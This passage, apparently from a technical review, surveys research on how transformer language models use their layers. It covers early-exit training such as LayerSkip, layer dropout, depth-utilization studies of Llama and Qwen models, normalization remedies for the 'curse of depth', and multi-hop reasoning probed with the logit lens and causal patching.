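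On summaries with a tolerance of 0.1, the decoder skipped more than two layers on average, but the repeated softmax more than doubled its arithmetic per token. The decoder still ran faster because the hardware can compute the softmax score and the next layer in parallel.

### A loss that rewards being right sooner

The eight-layer model could answer so early because its training had included the middle layers. Schuster and colleagues gave each layer its own cross-entropy loss $\mathcal{L}_i$, using the same unembedding throughout, and minimized

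$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\omega_i\,\mathcal{L}_i,\qquad \omega_i=\frac{i}{1+2+\cdots+L}.$$

The ordinary loss is the special case in which the last layer has all the weight. In the eight-layer decoder, the last layer has 8/36 of the weight, or 22%, and the seven layers below share the other 78%.

Networks A and B have the same ordinary loss, but their summed losses differ because A's answer settles at layer 10 and B's at layer 30. Suppose a layer's loss is 3 before the answer appears and 0.5 from then on. With the weights above, the total loss is 0.71 for network A and 2.56 for network B. If the answer appears one layer earlier, the total falls by 2.5 times that layer's weight.

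The gradient changes as well. Instead of one direct signal from the top of the stack, a layer now receives a direct signal from its own exit and from every exit above it:

$$\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_l}\right)_{\text{direct}}=\sum_{i=l}^{L}\omega_i\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_i}{\partial h_i}.$$

Layer 1 therefore receives a training signal from all eight exits, while layer 8 receives one only from its own. This explicitly pushes the model toward early answers, but it doesn't penalize computation. All the layers run at every training step, and the loss has no term, such as a ponder cost, that grows with the number of layers used.

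Training pressure to settle answers early does not make every layer usable. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) considers the same kind of weighted loss and found that T5-large scored almost zero on ROUGE-L when it used only its earliest layers. With early exit, the model also wrote abnormally long sentences, so it took more time than without early exit. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) reports that 32-layer models were often overconfident in wrong answers at early layers, and allows exits only from layer 16 onward.

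### LayerSkip adds the pressure to Llama models

Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *LayerSkip*, first tested an ordinary model, Meta's 32-layer Llama 1 7B, by applying its unembedding after every layer while it completed a Python function. A token needed 23.45 layers on average, so even a perfect exit rule would have saved only about a quarter of the computation. The "for" that opens a loop took all 32 layers, though it looks easy to predict. At another position, "range" was the top prediction by layer 7, stopped being the top prediction between layers 22 and 26, and then returned. This was only one prompt, but it gave the researchers a reason to change the training.

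Their recipe has two parts. Layer dropout skips layers at random during training:

$$h_{l+1}=h_l+M(p_l)\,f_l(h_l),\qquad p_l=p_{\max}\left(2^{\,l/(L-1)}-1\right),$$

where layers count from 0 and $M(p_l)$ is 0 with probability $p_l$ and 1 otherwise. The formula leaves out an optional factor that varies the rates over the course of training. The first layer always runs, and the last has the highest chance of being absent.

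Layer dropout also favours network A over network B, even though it computes no loss at middle layers. With 32 layers and $p_{\max} = 0.1$, dropout keeps all ten of network A's working layers for about 90% of training samples, but it keeps all ten of network B's, which sit near the top, for only about 47%. Dropout therefore raises the final loss more often when the important work happens in late layers.

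The other part is an early-exit loss, again a weighted sum over layers that share one unembedding. The weights rise roughly with the square of depth because prediction is easier at later layers. Elhoushi and colleagues found that applying this loss to every layer at every step slowed training and lowered the last layer's accuracy, so they applied it to only some layers at a time, either in rotation or one after another from the top down.

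LayerSkip continued pretraining Llama 2 7B on 52 billion tokens and Llama 3 8B on 419 billion, then compared each model with its original version. Both models have 32 layers. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss, so lower is better. The other rows give percentages of correct answers.

| Model and test | Layer 16, original | Layer 16, LayerSkip | Layer 32, original | Layer 32, LayerSkip |
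|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Wikipedia perplexity | 1,900 | 8.12 | 4.32 | 4.30 |
| Llama 2 7B, HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 31.5 | 43.8 | 57.0 | 56.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 38.9 | 40.2 | 46.0 | 43.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA (open questions) | 0.6 | 11.8 | 58.5 | 56.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, Wikipedia perplexity | 110,000 | 12.2 | 5.63 | 5.38 |
| Llama 3 8B, HellaSwag | 28.0 | 44.8 | 60.0 | 59.2 |
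| Llama 3 8B, MMLU | 27.6 | 38.1 | 66.5 | 60.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.0 | 14.8 | 65.5 | 62.5 |

Results from exiting at layer 16 improved on every test shown but stayed well short of the full model's on most. Multiple-choice tests make the original middle layers look better than they are, since the model only has to rank a few options with a single token. On open questions, where the model must produce several correct tokens from the whole vocabulary, the original middle layers were almost useless.

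LayerSkip usually reduced accuracy at the last layer slightly, but Llama 3 8B lost six points on MMLU and fell from 54.2% to 45.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These losses can't be attributed entirely to training for early accuracy, because the LayerSkip models also trained on billions of extra tokens from a different mix of text.

A smaller experiment comes closer to a fair comparison. Elhoushi and colleagues fine-tuned a 24-layer Llama model with 1.5 billion parameters, with and without LayerSkip, on TOPv2, a task that turns requests into structured commands. Without LayerSkip, the model got 85.9% of the commands exactly right at the last layer and none once layers were removed. With LayerSkip, it got 62.9% right after 6 layers, 79.4% after 12 and 82.9% after all 24, three points below the ordinary model.

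LayerSkip can also use the later layers to correct the errors of early exit. The early layers draft several tokens, and the remaining layers verify them all at once. In one summarization test, Llama 2 7B drafted with its first 8 layers, and the full model accepted 68.9% of the drafted tokens. Generation ran 1.86 times as fast with almost no change in quality. Without verification, exiting at layer 8 cut the ROUGE-2 score from 0.079 to 0.012. Early exit can ruin a text even when it gets most tokens right, because each wrong token becomes part of the context for the tokens after it.

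### What early accuracy costs the last layer

This drawback arises because the exits share layers. *Confidence-gated training for efficient early-exit neural networks* (2025) explains that gradients from different exits can conflict, since the change that most helps layer 8 predict the next token may remove something that layer 20 needs. One remedy, used in the *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026), is to give the exits more weight at first, so that the lower layers learn faster, and then reduce that weight so that the exits don't interfere with the full model near the end of training.

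Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Drop Dropout*, measured how much layer dropout alone, without an exit loss, worsens a model's loss. They trained models from scratch on 20 tokens per parameter and tuned the training settings for the comparison. In a model with 906 million parameters, dropout at a constant rate raised the final validation loss by 1.01%, from 1.953 to 1.972. When the rates started twice as high and fell steadily to zero, the loss was 1.955, only 0.10% higher than without dropout. Both versions skipped 10% of the layer computation during training.

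The falling schedule raised loss less in larger models, by 0.82% at 271 million parameters, 0.28% at 503 million and 0.10% at 906 million. The increase grew with the amount of dropout. In the largest of these models, skipping 20% of the computation raised loss by 1.55%, while skipping 5% gave a loss of 1.951, slightly below the ordinary model's.

Models trained with layer dropout tolerated early exit much better. Their loss stayed steady when they stopped several layers early, whereas the ordinary models' loss rose sharply when they stopped even one layer early. The benefit remained when the dropout rate fell during training, even though it was almost zero by the end. Dropping only every other layer did not help early exit. This may be because two neighbouring layers were then never dropped together, so the model was never trained to work without its top few layers.

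Early exits could improve simply because the middle layers use coordinates better suited to the unembedding. To decode the exits better, Elhoushi and colleagues froze the finished models and trained an extra transformer layer at several exits to match the final predictions. Like a tuned lens, such a layer can translate coordinates, but it can also do some computation of its own. The models trained with dropout still had lower exit losses at all three sizes, so dropout probably moved some useful computation to earlier layers, as well as making the results easier to decode.

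### Pressure in ordinary training

CALM and LayerSkip show that a model can predict many tokens using only its earlier layers, and that researchers can train it to do so. Neither result is evidence that ordinary training pushes answers toward early layers, because in both cases the researchers changed the training to encourage early answers.

The models with 906 million parameters are more informative because their final losses were nearly equal, at 1.955 with dropout on the falling schedule and 1.953 without it, while their losses at middle exits differed clearly. They are a practical counterpart to networks A and B, and ordinary training produced the one that depends more on its last layers. Ordinary training might still somewhat favor early answers, but it did not find the solution with earlier answers, which had almost the same loss.

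In another LayerSkip experiment, Elhoushi and colleagues trained a 24-layer Llama model from scratch three times, on roughly 26, 52 and 105 billion tokens, and measured perplexity on computer code at layers 12 and 24. With ordinary training, more tokens lowered perplexity at layer 24 but raised it drastically at layer 12. Layer dropout reduced the rise, and the early-exit loss prevented it. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) likewise finds that longer pretraining makes early exit less reliable.

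The perplexity was measured with the logit lens, so its rise could reflect a change of coordinates at layer 12 rather than answers moving to later layers.

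## What the second half of Llama 3.1 70B does

Early exit removes every layer above a chosen point, so it can't show what any one of those layers contributes. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, examined the layers of Llama 3.1 70B, an ordinary pre-layer-norm transformer with 80 layers, one at a time. Most of the measurements use only 10 random GSM8K problems, enough to show large differences between layers but not to give exact values.

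Csordás and colleagues recount that Gromov and colleagues had earlier deleted half of a model's layers without much effect on MMLU, though performance on mathematics suffered. Csordás and colleagues therefore work mostly with mathematics, where missing layers do the most damage.

### Smaller updates after the middle

The first measurement compares the length of each layer's update with the length of the stream it joins:

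$$\frac{\lVert f_l(h_{l-1})\rVert}{\lVert h_{l-1}\rVert}.$$

This ratio stays relatively high through the first half of the network, drops sharply near the middle, and rises again only in the last few layers. The drop is largest for the attention steps.

The direction of the updates changes at about the same depth. A positive cosine similarity between an update and the stream means the layer strengthens something already there, a negative one means it erases something, and a value near zero suggests that it adds something new. After a short stretch of positive values near the bottom, most layers in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B erase, while those from the middle onward strengthen. The measure is crude, because a layer that erases one feature and adds another looks the same as one that only erases.

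Near the middle of the model, the logit lens's divergence from the final distribution also starts to fall, and its top five tokens start to overlap much more with the model's final top five. This suggests that the prediction forms during the second half, although the logit lens may miss earlier answers represented in different coordinates from the final layer's.

### Skipping a layer for current and future tokens

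To find out which layers depend on one another, Csordás and colleagues ran each prompt twice, the second time with one layer passing its input on unchanged. With $\Delta_l$ for the update of a later layer $l$ in the normal run and $\bar\Delta_l$ for its update in the altered run, the effect of the skipped layer is

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta_l-\bar\Delta_l\rVert}{\lVert \Delta_l\rVert}.$$

A value of 0 means that layer $l$ does exactly what it did before, and a value of 1 means that the change is as large as the original update. The recorded value is the maximum over all tokens and prompts, so a layer with a rare but important use still counts.

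Skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly changed the updates made by later layers. Skipping one in the second half changed later updates much less, but it changed the model's output probabilities about as much as skipping an early layer did.

A second version of the test separated effects on the current token from effects on future ones. It skipped a layer only up to a chosen position in the text and measured the effects only after that position, so any effect had to travel through attention. Layers in the second half had almost no influence on later computation, apart from a few at the top, and little influence on later predictions.

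Around layer 40, Llama 3.1 70B has mostly settled what a token passes on to later tokens, but not what it predicts at that token. The residual stream there already contains nearly everything that later tokens will use from it, while the next 40 layers do as much to determine the prediction as the first 40. Stopping at layer 40 would therefore make predictions much worse, as stopping early did for the ordinary Llama models in the LayerSkip comparison.

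Csordás and colleagues say it seems wasteful for a model to devote half its layers to refining probabilities, since most uses depend only on the top few tokens. But cross-entropy loss rewards this refinement, because the loss falls as the correct token's probability rises, even if the top prediction stays the same.

The 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 and the instruction-tuned 70B version gave similar results. The pattern was weaker in Qwen 3 8B and 14B. Qwen 3 32B was an exception, as its early layers mattered less than its late ones. It began to combine information across tokens only around layer 40, where a single layer collected most of what the earlier ones had computed. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) applied the same methods to the older Qwen 2.5 family and found under-used depth at every size from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

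### Harder questions and deeper models

If late layers hold spare capacity, a model might draw on them for harder questions. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score,

$$d=\frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l},$$

where $e_l$ is the average effect of skipping layer $l$ on later layers at future tokens. If only layers 10 and 30 had any effect, and the effect of layer 10 were three times as large, the score would be 15. With equal effects it would be 20.

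The researchers used competition-style problems from the MATH dataset, graded by difficulty, and questions from MQuAKE, which require chaining a known number of facts, or hops. The score stayed flat as difficulty or the number of hops increased, with 20 random examples at each level or hop count. The score covers only effects on future tokens, so it doesn't measure extra work on the current prediction. Curth and colleagues, however, did find some adaptive use of depth in their family stories.

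In another experiment, the researchers paired every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B with every layer of the deeper Qwen 2.5 14B, and trained a linear map for each pair to predict the larger model's stream from the smaller one's. The predictions were most accurate between layers at the same relative depth, such as a quarter of the way up each model. The researchers conclude that the deeper model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers.

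This result comes from only one pair of models, but it is some evidence against a speed prior, meaning a tendency of training to favour answers that take as few layers as possible. With such a prior, a 40-layer model could do in its first 20 layers what a 20-layer model does and leave the rest unused. The last layer of the shallow model would then match layer 20 of the deep one. Instead it matches the end of the deep model, which suggests that training spread the computation across all the available layers.

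The extra layers do seem to help. Across 132 open base models, deeper models scored better on a public leaderboard, even in a regression that controlled for width.

### Why a later layer turns the stream less

Csordás and colleagues attribute the weaker late updates to the architecture. Pre-layer-norm normalizes the input to each layer, so all layers produce outputs of about the same length at the start of training. The residual stream itself isn't normalized and grows as layers add to it, so later updates are smaller relative to the stream.

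Suppose the embedding has length 1 and each layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the stream. By Pythagoras, the stream has length $\sqrt{l}$ when it reaches layer $l$, and that layer turns it by $\arctan(1/\sqrt{l})$. The turn is 45 degrees at layer 1, 9 degrees at layer 40 and 6.4 degrees at layer 80.

Training could compensate by giving later layers larger weights. For layer 80 to turn the stream by 45 degrees, its output would need a length of about 9, and more if the outputs of the layers below had also grown. But weight decay discourages this, because under a squared penalty, multiplying a weight matrix by nine multiplies its penalty by about 80. The penalty does not depend on a layer's position, but because the stream grows with depth, strong updates near the top need larger weights and are therefore penalized more.

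This reasoning also helps explain why late layers can matter so much to the output. The final stream is the sum of all the updates, so an update of length 1 from layer 80 contributes as much to it directly as one from layer 1, although layer 1 also influences the 79 layers above it.

However, this doesn't fully explain Llama 3.1 70B. In the example, the turn shrinks smoothly, and most of the decline comes in the first few layers. In the real model, the relative size of the updates stays up for the first half of the layers and then falls abruptly. Qwen 3 32B has the same kind of normalization but doesn't follow this pattern.

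It is also unclear whether weight decay makes late layers less useful. Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) report in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* that models trained with more weight decay had lower variance in the residual stream and a larger number of effective layers. They attribute this to weight decay shrinking the updates of all layers, which limits the growth in variance that makes late layers less effective. If they are right, weight decay may do more to keep late layers useful than to weaken them.

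### Whether the training objective is responsible

The cause might instead be what the models learn to predict. A language model has to predict every token of a text, including tokens nobody could guess, such as the numbers in a new arithmetic question. It may use its late layers to spread probability over the many possible tokens.

To test this, Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic, some to predict both the question and the answer and others to predict only the answer. The answer-only models used more of their layers on the answer. So did MoEUT, a design that applies the same layers repeatedly, even when it also had to predict the question. The objective and the architecture both seem to matter, but the evidence is a manual inspection of four examples. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same arithmetic barely changed how it used its layers.

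*From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) applied the layer-skipping test to 26 protein models from seven families. These models treat a protein as a sequence of amino-acid tokens. Some predict the next token, others fill in masked tokens, and others learn to reverse a gradual corruption of the sequence. In nearly all of them, skipping late layers had little effect on the computation at other positions, and in most families this pattern was clearer in larger models.

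The pattern can therefore occur without next-token prediction. In ESM3, which also takes protein structure and function as input, the least influential layers were mainly the earliest. The study compares existing models without changing their training, so it can't establish whether residual growth causes the pattern in the others.

### Moving the normalization

In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) did change the training. They first removed single layers from several large models and found that most layers beyond the 18th in DeepSeek-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 2 13B made little difference to MMLU scores. BERT-Large, an older post-layer-norm model, showed the reverse. It normalizes the stream itself after each addition, which keeps the stream from growing.

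Since these models differ in many ways, the researchers trained two 12-layer models with 130 million parameters that differed only in where the normalization is placed. They removed each layer in turn and tested the models on school science questions. In the pre-layer-norm model, most layers after the first could be removed with little loss of accuracy. In the post-layer-norm model, the early layers mattered little and the late ones were essential.

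At this size, the paper reports a perplexity of 26.73 for pre-layer-norm and 26.95 for post-layer-norm, a difference in loss of less than 0.01. No experiment so far comes closer to networks A and B, because the two losses are almost equal, the important layers are at opposite ends, and only the normalization differs. The comparison doesn't extend to larger models, because post-layer-norm training failed at 250 million parameters and above.

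Sun and colleagues explain the pre-layer-norm result through derivatives. Normalization divides the stream by its standard deviation $\sigma$, so a given change in the stream alters the normalized values less when $\sigma$ is larger. The derivative of a layer's output with respect to its input is the identity plus a term that shrinks roughly as $1/\sigma$. If the variance grows exponentially with depth, the deepest layers come close to passing their input on unchanged. The proof assumes independent, normally distributed weights and activations. Exponential growth is only its upper bound on the variance. At the lower bound the variance grows linearly, and the conclusion doesn't follow.

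### Rescaling the layers

The proposed remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, keeps pre-layer-norm but multiplies the normalized input of layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt{l}$. After 10,000 training steps, the variance at the last layer of the small model was about 25, compared with about 175 without the scaling. With the scaling, removing late layers hurt accuracy more, and the layers were more equal in importance. The loss was also lower, both in this model and in larger ones.

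If a layer's output shrinks in proportion to its input, LayerNorm Scaling makes late updates even weaker relative to the stream at the start of training. In the example above, layer 80 would add a vector of length 0.11 to a stream of length 2.4, turning the stream by 2.6 degrees instead of 6.4. Any benefit to late layers therefore has to come from what they learn afterwards.

In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) found no such benefit. They trained models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on 200 and 400 billion tokens. At both sizes, LayerNorm Scaling gave a lower depth score than ordinary training, and tuned-lens predictions resembled the final ones in earlier layers. Accuracy on a reasoning test also peaked at an earlier layer, the opposite of what the remedy was meant to achieve.

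The two studies might conflict because they used different measures or because their training runs differed greatly in length. Sun and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model on about three tokens per parameter, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained on about 235. *LayerRoPE* (2026) compares methods at up to 512 layers, with the learning rate tuned for each. It reports that the remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, gets worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary pre-layer-norm keeps improving up to 256.

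A different approach is to shrink every layer's output equally. *Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CompleteP, which multiplies each layer's output by a factor inversely proportional to the number of layers $L$ and adjusts the learning rate and other settings to match. If each of 80 layers adds a vector of length 1/80 to a stream of length 1, the stream hardly grows, so at the start of training every layer, early or late, turns it by about 0.7 degrees.

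CompleteP lowered the loss, and by more in deeper models. But in a 32-layer model, a version that used $1/\sqrt{L}$ instead had a higher loss than the baseline (2.326 compared with 2.302). In the example, that factor also keeps the stream from growing by more than about 41%, so limiting growth can't fully explain CompleteP's success. The researchers give two other reasons. No layer ends up in the "lazy" regime, where training changes it so little that a linear approximation describes the effect, and settings tuned on a two-layer model remain suitable for deep ones. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a badly tuned baseline. The results concern loss and benchmark scores, so they don't show whether late layers did more work.

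### Growing a model from the middle

Kapl and colleagues got the clearest increase in the work done by late layers, and they did it without changing the scaling. They trained models that start shallow and become deeper during training. Their method, LIDAS, repeatedly inserts a block of four layers, copied from existing layers, into the middle of the network. The copies start out identical and diverge as training continues. The finished 1.7-billion-parameter model has the same 24-layer architecture as the ordinary one.

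The table lists this result with the others. Losses are comparable only within a row, and a dash means the comparison doesn't measure how much the model relies on its late layers. The losses in the first row are converted from perplexities.

| Change | Model | Loss, ordinary | Loss, changed | Reliance on late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm Scaling (Sun and colleagues) | 130M, 2.2 billion tokens | 3.29 | 3.25 | Greater |
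| LayerNorm Scaling (Sun and colleagues) | 7B, 20 billion tokens | 2.69 | 2.50 | – |
| LayerNorm Scaling (Kapl and colleagues) | 1.7B, 400 billion tokens | 1.96 | 1.97 | Smaller |
| CompleteP (Dey and colleagues) | 1.5B, 32 layers | 2.302 | 2.286 | – |
| CompleteP (Dey and colleagues) | 1.5B, 179 layers | 2.386 | 2.330 | – |
| Growth with LIDAS (Kapl and colleagues) | 1.7B, 400 billion tokens | 1.96 | 1.96 | Greater |

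On a task that requires tracking variables, the ordinary model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown model kept improving until layer 24. The grown model also solved more arithmetic word problems (18.6% compared with 13.8%), and its training took 23% less compute. The two models scored about the same on factual questions.

Ordinary training therefore reaches neither the solution that settles answers earliest at a given loss nor the one that settles them latest. The 906-million-parameter model trained with layer dropout relies less on its last layers than its ordinary counterpart does, and the grown model relies on them more, each at almost the same loss as ordinary training. Where the answer settles depends on details of the training procedure, and other influences may also matter, such as gradients that travel mostly along short paths.

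Comparison with the grown model also makes a weak second half look more like a defect of training than a way to save computation. The ordinary model finishes at layer 18 but still runs all 24 layers, so it saves no computation, and it reasons worse. This explanation isn't certain, because growing a model by copying layers also produces blocks that repeat similar steps, and the better reasoning may come from that repetition rather than from later answers. Rescaling has improved the loss in several experiments, but only the smallest model in the table also shows more late-layer work, and the much longer runs point the other way.

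## Whether harder problems take more layers

A general preference for early answers is different from using only the layers a problem needs. A 32-layer model that settles every answer at layer 12, whether the question is easy or hard, settles early but doesn't adapt its depth to the problem. A model that settles easy answers at layer 24 and hard ones at layer 30 does adapt, although all its answers come late. The depth score of Llama 3.1 70B stayed flat as questions got harder, which suggests no adaptation. Curth and colleagues reexamined the question with a task that let them control difficulty more closely, and found some adaptation.

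### Family stories with two to ten hops

The task was again to name the relation between two people in a short family story. In a two-hop story, Michael has a son named John, and John has a sister named Elizabeth. The text ends with "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", and the model should continue with "daughter". Each further hop adds one relation. The stories had two to ten hops, with 100 test stories for each length and no distracting facts. All 14 possible answers, such as "aunt" and "grandson", are single tokens, so the model can't write out intermediate steps in its answer.

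Curth and colleagues applied the logit lens at the last token of each story, in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama models with up to 14 billion parameters. Family words became readable about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Phi-4 reached this point earliest and the Qwen 2.5 models latest.

In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer regardless of story length. In four larger ones (Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B), it began to rise several layers earlier for easier stories. The smaller models solved few stories of any length, so their results provide little evidence about whether models use more layers for harder stories.

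Some answers that were readable at intermediate layers were lost by the last layer. Phi-4-Reasoning was right on up to 50% of the ten-hop stories at intermediate layers but on only 10% at the last layer, often because it predicted a blank to fill in. The researchers suspect this happened because they did not use a chat format.

### Tracing when the model uses each fact

The logit lens shows when an answer becomes readable, but not when the model gathers the facts behind it. To find that out, Curth and colleagues used causal patching, which copies a hidden state (the residual-stream vector at one token and one layer) from one run of a model into another. They changed one relation in a story, for instance from "brother" to "father", so that the answer changed too. They then ran the changed story with a single vector copied from the original run, and measured how far this restored the original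 answer:

$$R=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{d_{\text{patched}}-d_{\text{changed}}}{d_{\text{original}}-d_{\text{changed}}}\right\}.$$

Here $d$ is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one. If $d$ is 4 in the original run, $-4$ in the changed run and 2 after patching, the recovery is 6/8, or 0.75.

Patching the changed word works at low layers, before its information has moved to other tokens, and patching the last token works at high layers, once the relevant information has arrived there. In the layers between, where neither patch works well, the information is moving from one token to the other.

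In the pretrained models, information generally left the changed word at lower layers when the story was longer. On average, it also began to reach the last token at lower layers, which may leave more layers to work out the answer. However, it did not reach the last token earlier in longer stories with a wider mix of relations. Each setting had at most 30 stories, because patching every token at every layer takes a lot of compute.

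### Fine-tuning makes the difference clearer

The fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models were trained on 1,000 stories, with a loss on the answer token only. After full fine-tuning, accuracy under the logit lens rose at later layers for longer stories, especially in the larger models, but after LoRA it rose at about the same layer for all lengths. Patching, however, showed adaptation to story length after both kinds of training. For longer stories, information began to move between tokens at an earlier layer and finished at a later one.

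The effect was strongest when training could change all of a model's weights. The fully fine-tuned models used all their layers for the family relations, while the LoRA models still used their early layers to assemble words from tokens, as the original models did. Full fine-tuning also severely damaged general language ability, raising GPT-2 XL's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 14.2 to over 1,000, compared with 14.5 after LoRA.

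After full fine-tuning, answers can be read at earlier layers, perhaps only because the coordinates in the middle layers changed. But such a change should affect short and long stories alike, so it does not easily explain the gap between them.

These models did worse on longer stories, of 11 to 15 hops. Curth and colleagues suggest this is because the models had learned to spread the work for the lengths they were trained on across all their layers, leaving none spare for longer ones. If so, unused layers at the top of a network aren't necessarily wasted.

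### Why another study found no adaptation

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* compared Qwen 2.5 models on everyday sentences (HellaSwag), school mathematics (GSM8K) and competition mathematics (AIME24). It defines effective depth in three ways: the layer where the average cosine similarity between layer updates and the residual stream turns from negative to positive, where the logit lens's KL divergence from the final distribution falls below half its maximum, and where the lens's top five tokens first overlap with the final top five by more than 30%.

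| Model | Measure of effective depth | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, 48 layers | Cosine similarity | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, 48 layers | KL divergence | 40 | 40 | 42 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, 48 layers | Top-five overlap | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, 64 layers | Cosine similarity | 43 | 46 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, 64 layers | KL divergence | 60 | 57 | 59 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, 64 layers | Top-five overlap | 61 | 59 | 60 |

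Effective depth hardly changes between the tasks, and by two of the measures the larger model uses slightly fewer layers for mathematics than for everyday sentences. The choice of measure matters far more. On HellaSwag, the 32-billion-parameter model has an effective depth of 43 by one definition and 61 by another. The measures can also be unstable. Measured by KL divergence, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had an effective depth of 20 on HellaSwag, 24 on AIME24 and 1 on GSM8K.

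Models trained to write long chains of reasoning did not use more depth than their base models either. The study concludes that they reason better because they write more steps, not because they compute more per token.

Curth and colleagues suspect the measures missed adaptation because they average over all the tokens of an answer. Even in the solution to a hard problem, many tokens are easy. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* found that in Pythia 6.9B, words such as "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average, while nouns and verbs did so closer to layer 20. Later tokens in an answer can also be easy to predict from earlier ones, as "York City" is once "New" is in the text. The paper also found that in correct three-token answers, the first token emerged around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12.

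Suppose a solution has 50 tokens and only two of them involve a difficult step. If those two settle at layer 30 on a harder problem rather than layer 20, the average settling layer rises by only 0.4. If the harder problem also needs a longer solution with more routine words, the average may fall. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* instead counts the share of tokens that settle beyond a chosen fraction of the depth. If the boundary is layer 25 and the other 48 tokens settle before it, that share would rise from zero to 4%.

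The three tests also differ in ways other than difficulty. A competition problem may be hard because it needs many written steps, each easy for the model once it has written the previous ones. The family stories avoid this confound by requiring the whole answer in one token.

Averaging probably isn't the full explanation, though. Curth and colleagues measured the size and direction of each layer's update to the residual stream on their own stories. The results were mixed for pretrained models, even at the last token alone. They were much clearer for fine-tuned models, whose updates were less aligned with the existing stream on longer stories. Since these measures can detect a strong effect, the mixed results before fine-tuning suggest that pretrained models adapt only a little.

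A model might still benefit from using its layers differently on hard problems. *Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (2025) describes a method that chooses which layers of a pretrained model to skip or repeat for each input. On harder tasks, the method spread computation more evenly over the layers. This is evidence about which layers can help, but the unmodified model may use its layers differently.

### Why intermediate results need to come early

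Even if it saves no time, working out part of a problem in an early layer gives later tokens more layers in which to use the result. Attention at each layer reads only that layer's inputs, so a fact computed at an earlier token's position in layer 20 can't reach later tokens before layer 21, which leaves only the remaining layers to use it.

To complete the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon, and from him to Yoko Ono. If the first step finishes at layer $a$ and the second needs $b$ more layers, a network with $L$ layers can complete both only if $a+b\le L$. With 32 layers, a first step that ends at layer 28 leaves only four layers for a second that needs six. The second step can also fail when enough layers remain, because each layer has its own weights. If only the lower layers store who married whom, the upper layers can't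 look it up.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied such two-step questions in six Llama and Pythia models. Starting with 82,020 questions, they removed any that a model could still answer when the song or the word "performer", or its equivalent in other questions, was left out. They then compared the questions the model answered correctly with those it got wrong despite knowing both facts separately.

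They read the hidden states with Patchscopes, which copies a state into another prompt designed to make the model describe it in words. This can reveal an entity in early layers where the logit lens doesn't show it. But the model processes the copied state further, so, like a tuned lens, the method may add some computation of its own.

When Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the intermediate entity (John Lennon in the example) first became readable at the end of the song's name, at layer 8.9 on average. The final answer became readable at the last token, at layer 13.5 on average. When the model failed, these averages were 11.9 and 17.2. They include only cases where the method found the entity, which it did for the intermediate entity in 46% of cases. In three of the other five models, the intermediate entity also appeared later when the model failed, though by only 0.2 layers in Llama 2 7B.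 In Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it appeared slightly earlier.

Back-patching provides better evidence. Biran and colleagues took a hidden state from a later layer, inserted it at the same token in an earlier layer, and let the model continue from there. This corrected 32% to 66% of the cases the model had failed, depending on the model and the token. But they counted a case as corrected if any combination of source and target layer worked, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 combinations. The percentages therefore measure how many failures back-patching could repair, not the accuracy of a usable method.

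### Order or extra computation

Back-patching also sends the state through some layers twice, so the gains could come from extra computation rather than having the intermediate result earlier. *Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) describes an experiment that separates the two explanations. The paper's main model was the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. In one task, a sentence about a fishing rod shows that "bank" means a river bank, and the model must then answer whether the bank is a geographical feature. Adding unrelated sentences makes the task harder.

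Lepori and colleagues describe this as a race. The representation of "bank" has to incorporate the word's meaning from the earlier sentence before the question's tokens attend to it. Using the logit lens, the researchers could identify the model's eventual yes or no from around layer 20, about halfway up. Blocking attention to the informative sentence reduced accuracy only in the first half of the layers. If the meaning of "bank" becomes clear only in the second half, it is too late to affect the answer.

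Ordinary back-patching of the word "bank" improved accuracy. Accuracy improved about as much when the researchers inserted the same late vector into every layer between the target and the source, which stopped those layers from processing it further. Random noise, tried at many layers and two strengths, helped far less. In this task, then, the benefit came from having the right meaning available early rather than from additional processing.

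Settling on an answer early can be a disadvantage here, because the model does so at the question's tokens halfway up the network and doesn't use a meaning that becomes clear at layer 25. To address this, *Back Attention* (2025) proposes letting lower layers use the states of higher ones after a first pass through the network.

### Longer chains don't always go in order

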